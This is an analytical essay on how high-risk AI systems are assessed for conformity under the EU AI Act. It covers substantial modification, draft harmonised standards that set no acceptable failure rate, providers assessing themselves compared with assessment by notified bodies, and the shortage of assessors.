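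Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documentation don't count as substantial. This exemption is sensible for small adjustments, because nobody could repeat a full assessment every week. But a provider might describe the planned changes so broadly that almost any retraining fits. An assessor should accept such a description only if it limits the changes and names the tests the provider will repeat for each one.

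The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange documents. The guidelines could settle whether replacing or removing a fallback counts as a substantial modification, as removing one surely should.

### Standards without a pass mark

An assessor who knows that a fallback fails once in 500 faults still has to decide whether that is good enough. The draft standards do not set an acceptable failure rate. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". DIS 24029-3 likewise requires the tester to set and justify a threshold before the assessment but does not supply one.

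Under prEN 18228, providers set their own failure limits, but they must do so before they see their test results. One ventilator manufacturer could set its limit at 1 failed switch in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, and both could follow the standard. This approach is defensible because the standard covers everything from exam grading to border control, and no single figure would suit every use. The integrity levels used in functional safety wouldn't help with harms that aren't physical.

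An assessor can still reject a threshold that the provider has not justified. For products whose failure can kill, product-specific standards should set the threshold, because otherwise the provider that chooses the least demanding one will have the easiest assessment.

prEN 18228 does give an assessor other things to check. Its contents list includes clauses on test plans, test reports, and the "implementation and verification" of risk control measures. If a provider lists a fallback as one of those measures, it will presumably have to show that the fallback is installed and works. CEN-CENELEC also devote an annex to acceptable interference with fundamental rights, which the job-application company will need more than any failure rate per hour.

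DIS 24029-3 is also useful for assessing a fail-safe plan because it treats handing control to an operator as a way of achieving robustness and allows the assessor to measure whether the system detects the conditions for that handover. Its statistical methods can find examples of failure, but the draft describes them as "not sound", meaning they can't guarantee that there are no failures.

EN 18286:2026, the quality management standard, is still the only finished standard in the group. A company that follows it can show that it has a procedure for testing fallbacks, but not that any fallback passed. Another draft, prEN 18285, is meant to provide a framework for conformity assessment. Portail Qualité listed it as under development in July 2026.

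The standards are later than CEN and CENELEC had hoped. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures from October 2025 to make them available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national members approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but the first version of a standard may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out, and providers who follow it will still get the presumption of conformity.

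### Whether providers should assess themselves

The obvious objection to internal control is that a provider with a product to sell chooses which faults to inject, sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. Jacobs and three colleagues add that Annex VI requires this assessment only once. When a notified body is involved, it returns to audit the quality management system and can test the AI system again. Under internal control, no outsider does this, although an AI system's behaviour may drift and a single inspection of an opaque model proves little. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves the organisations that do outside assessments. They therefore have a professional interest in such assessments, but their comparison of the procedures is accurate.

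Recital 125 of the AI Act justifies limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" on the grounds that professional certifiers know product safety but have little practice in judging risks to fundamental rights. Providers also know their systems far better than an outside assessor could, and they remain accountable after the assessment. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation, and a provider that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

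Internal control is weakest for the systems that mostly use it, because the threat of an authority asking for the file works well only for failures that people notice. A ventilator that stops will set off an investigation, but a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that the program misread a CV, so the authority may never have a reason to ask.

A notified body can choose faults to inject that the developers didn't think of, or hoped nobody would try. A provider could get much of that benefit without a notified body by having an independent tester choose the faults, and a large employer could insist on this before buying recruitment software. A notified body still can't test for 3,400 years, and Jacobs and colleagues report that other scholars have criticised notified bodies for being private firms under contract to the providers they assess.

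There are also too few assessors. The European Union's Omnibus cites the late arrival of national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for the postponement. In medical devices, where outside assessment is normal, the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) counted 53 notified bodies in its latest survey. Team-NB, an association of such bodies, expects that designation under the AI Act may not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices, and the association predicts bottlenecks. It also says assessments take more work without harmonised standards.

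The Omnibus lets bodies already approved under product law assess AI requirements if the authorities have checked their independence and their competence in AI. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The rules for products start on 2 August 2028, so a manufacturer whose notified body applies at the last moment could find out who will sign its certificate barely six months before the rules start.

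Article 43(6) allows the Commission to move recruitment, credit scoring and the other self-assessed uses to assessment by a notified body. In deciding, the Commission takes into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will be able to judge how well self-assessment has worked only if authorities ask some providers for their test results before anyone has complained.
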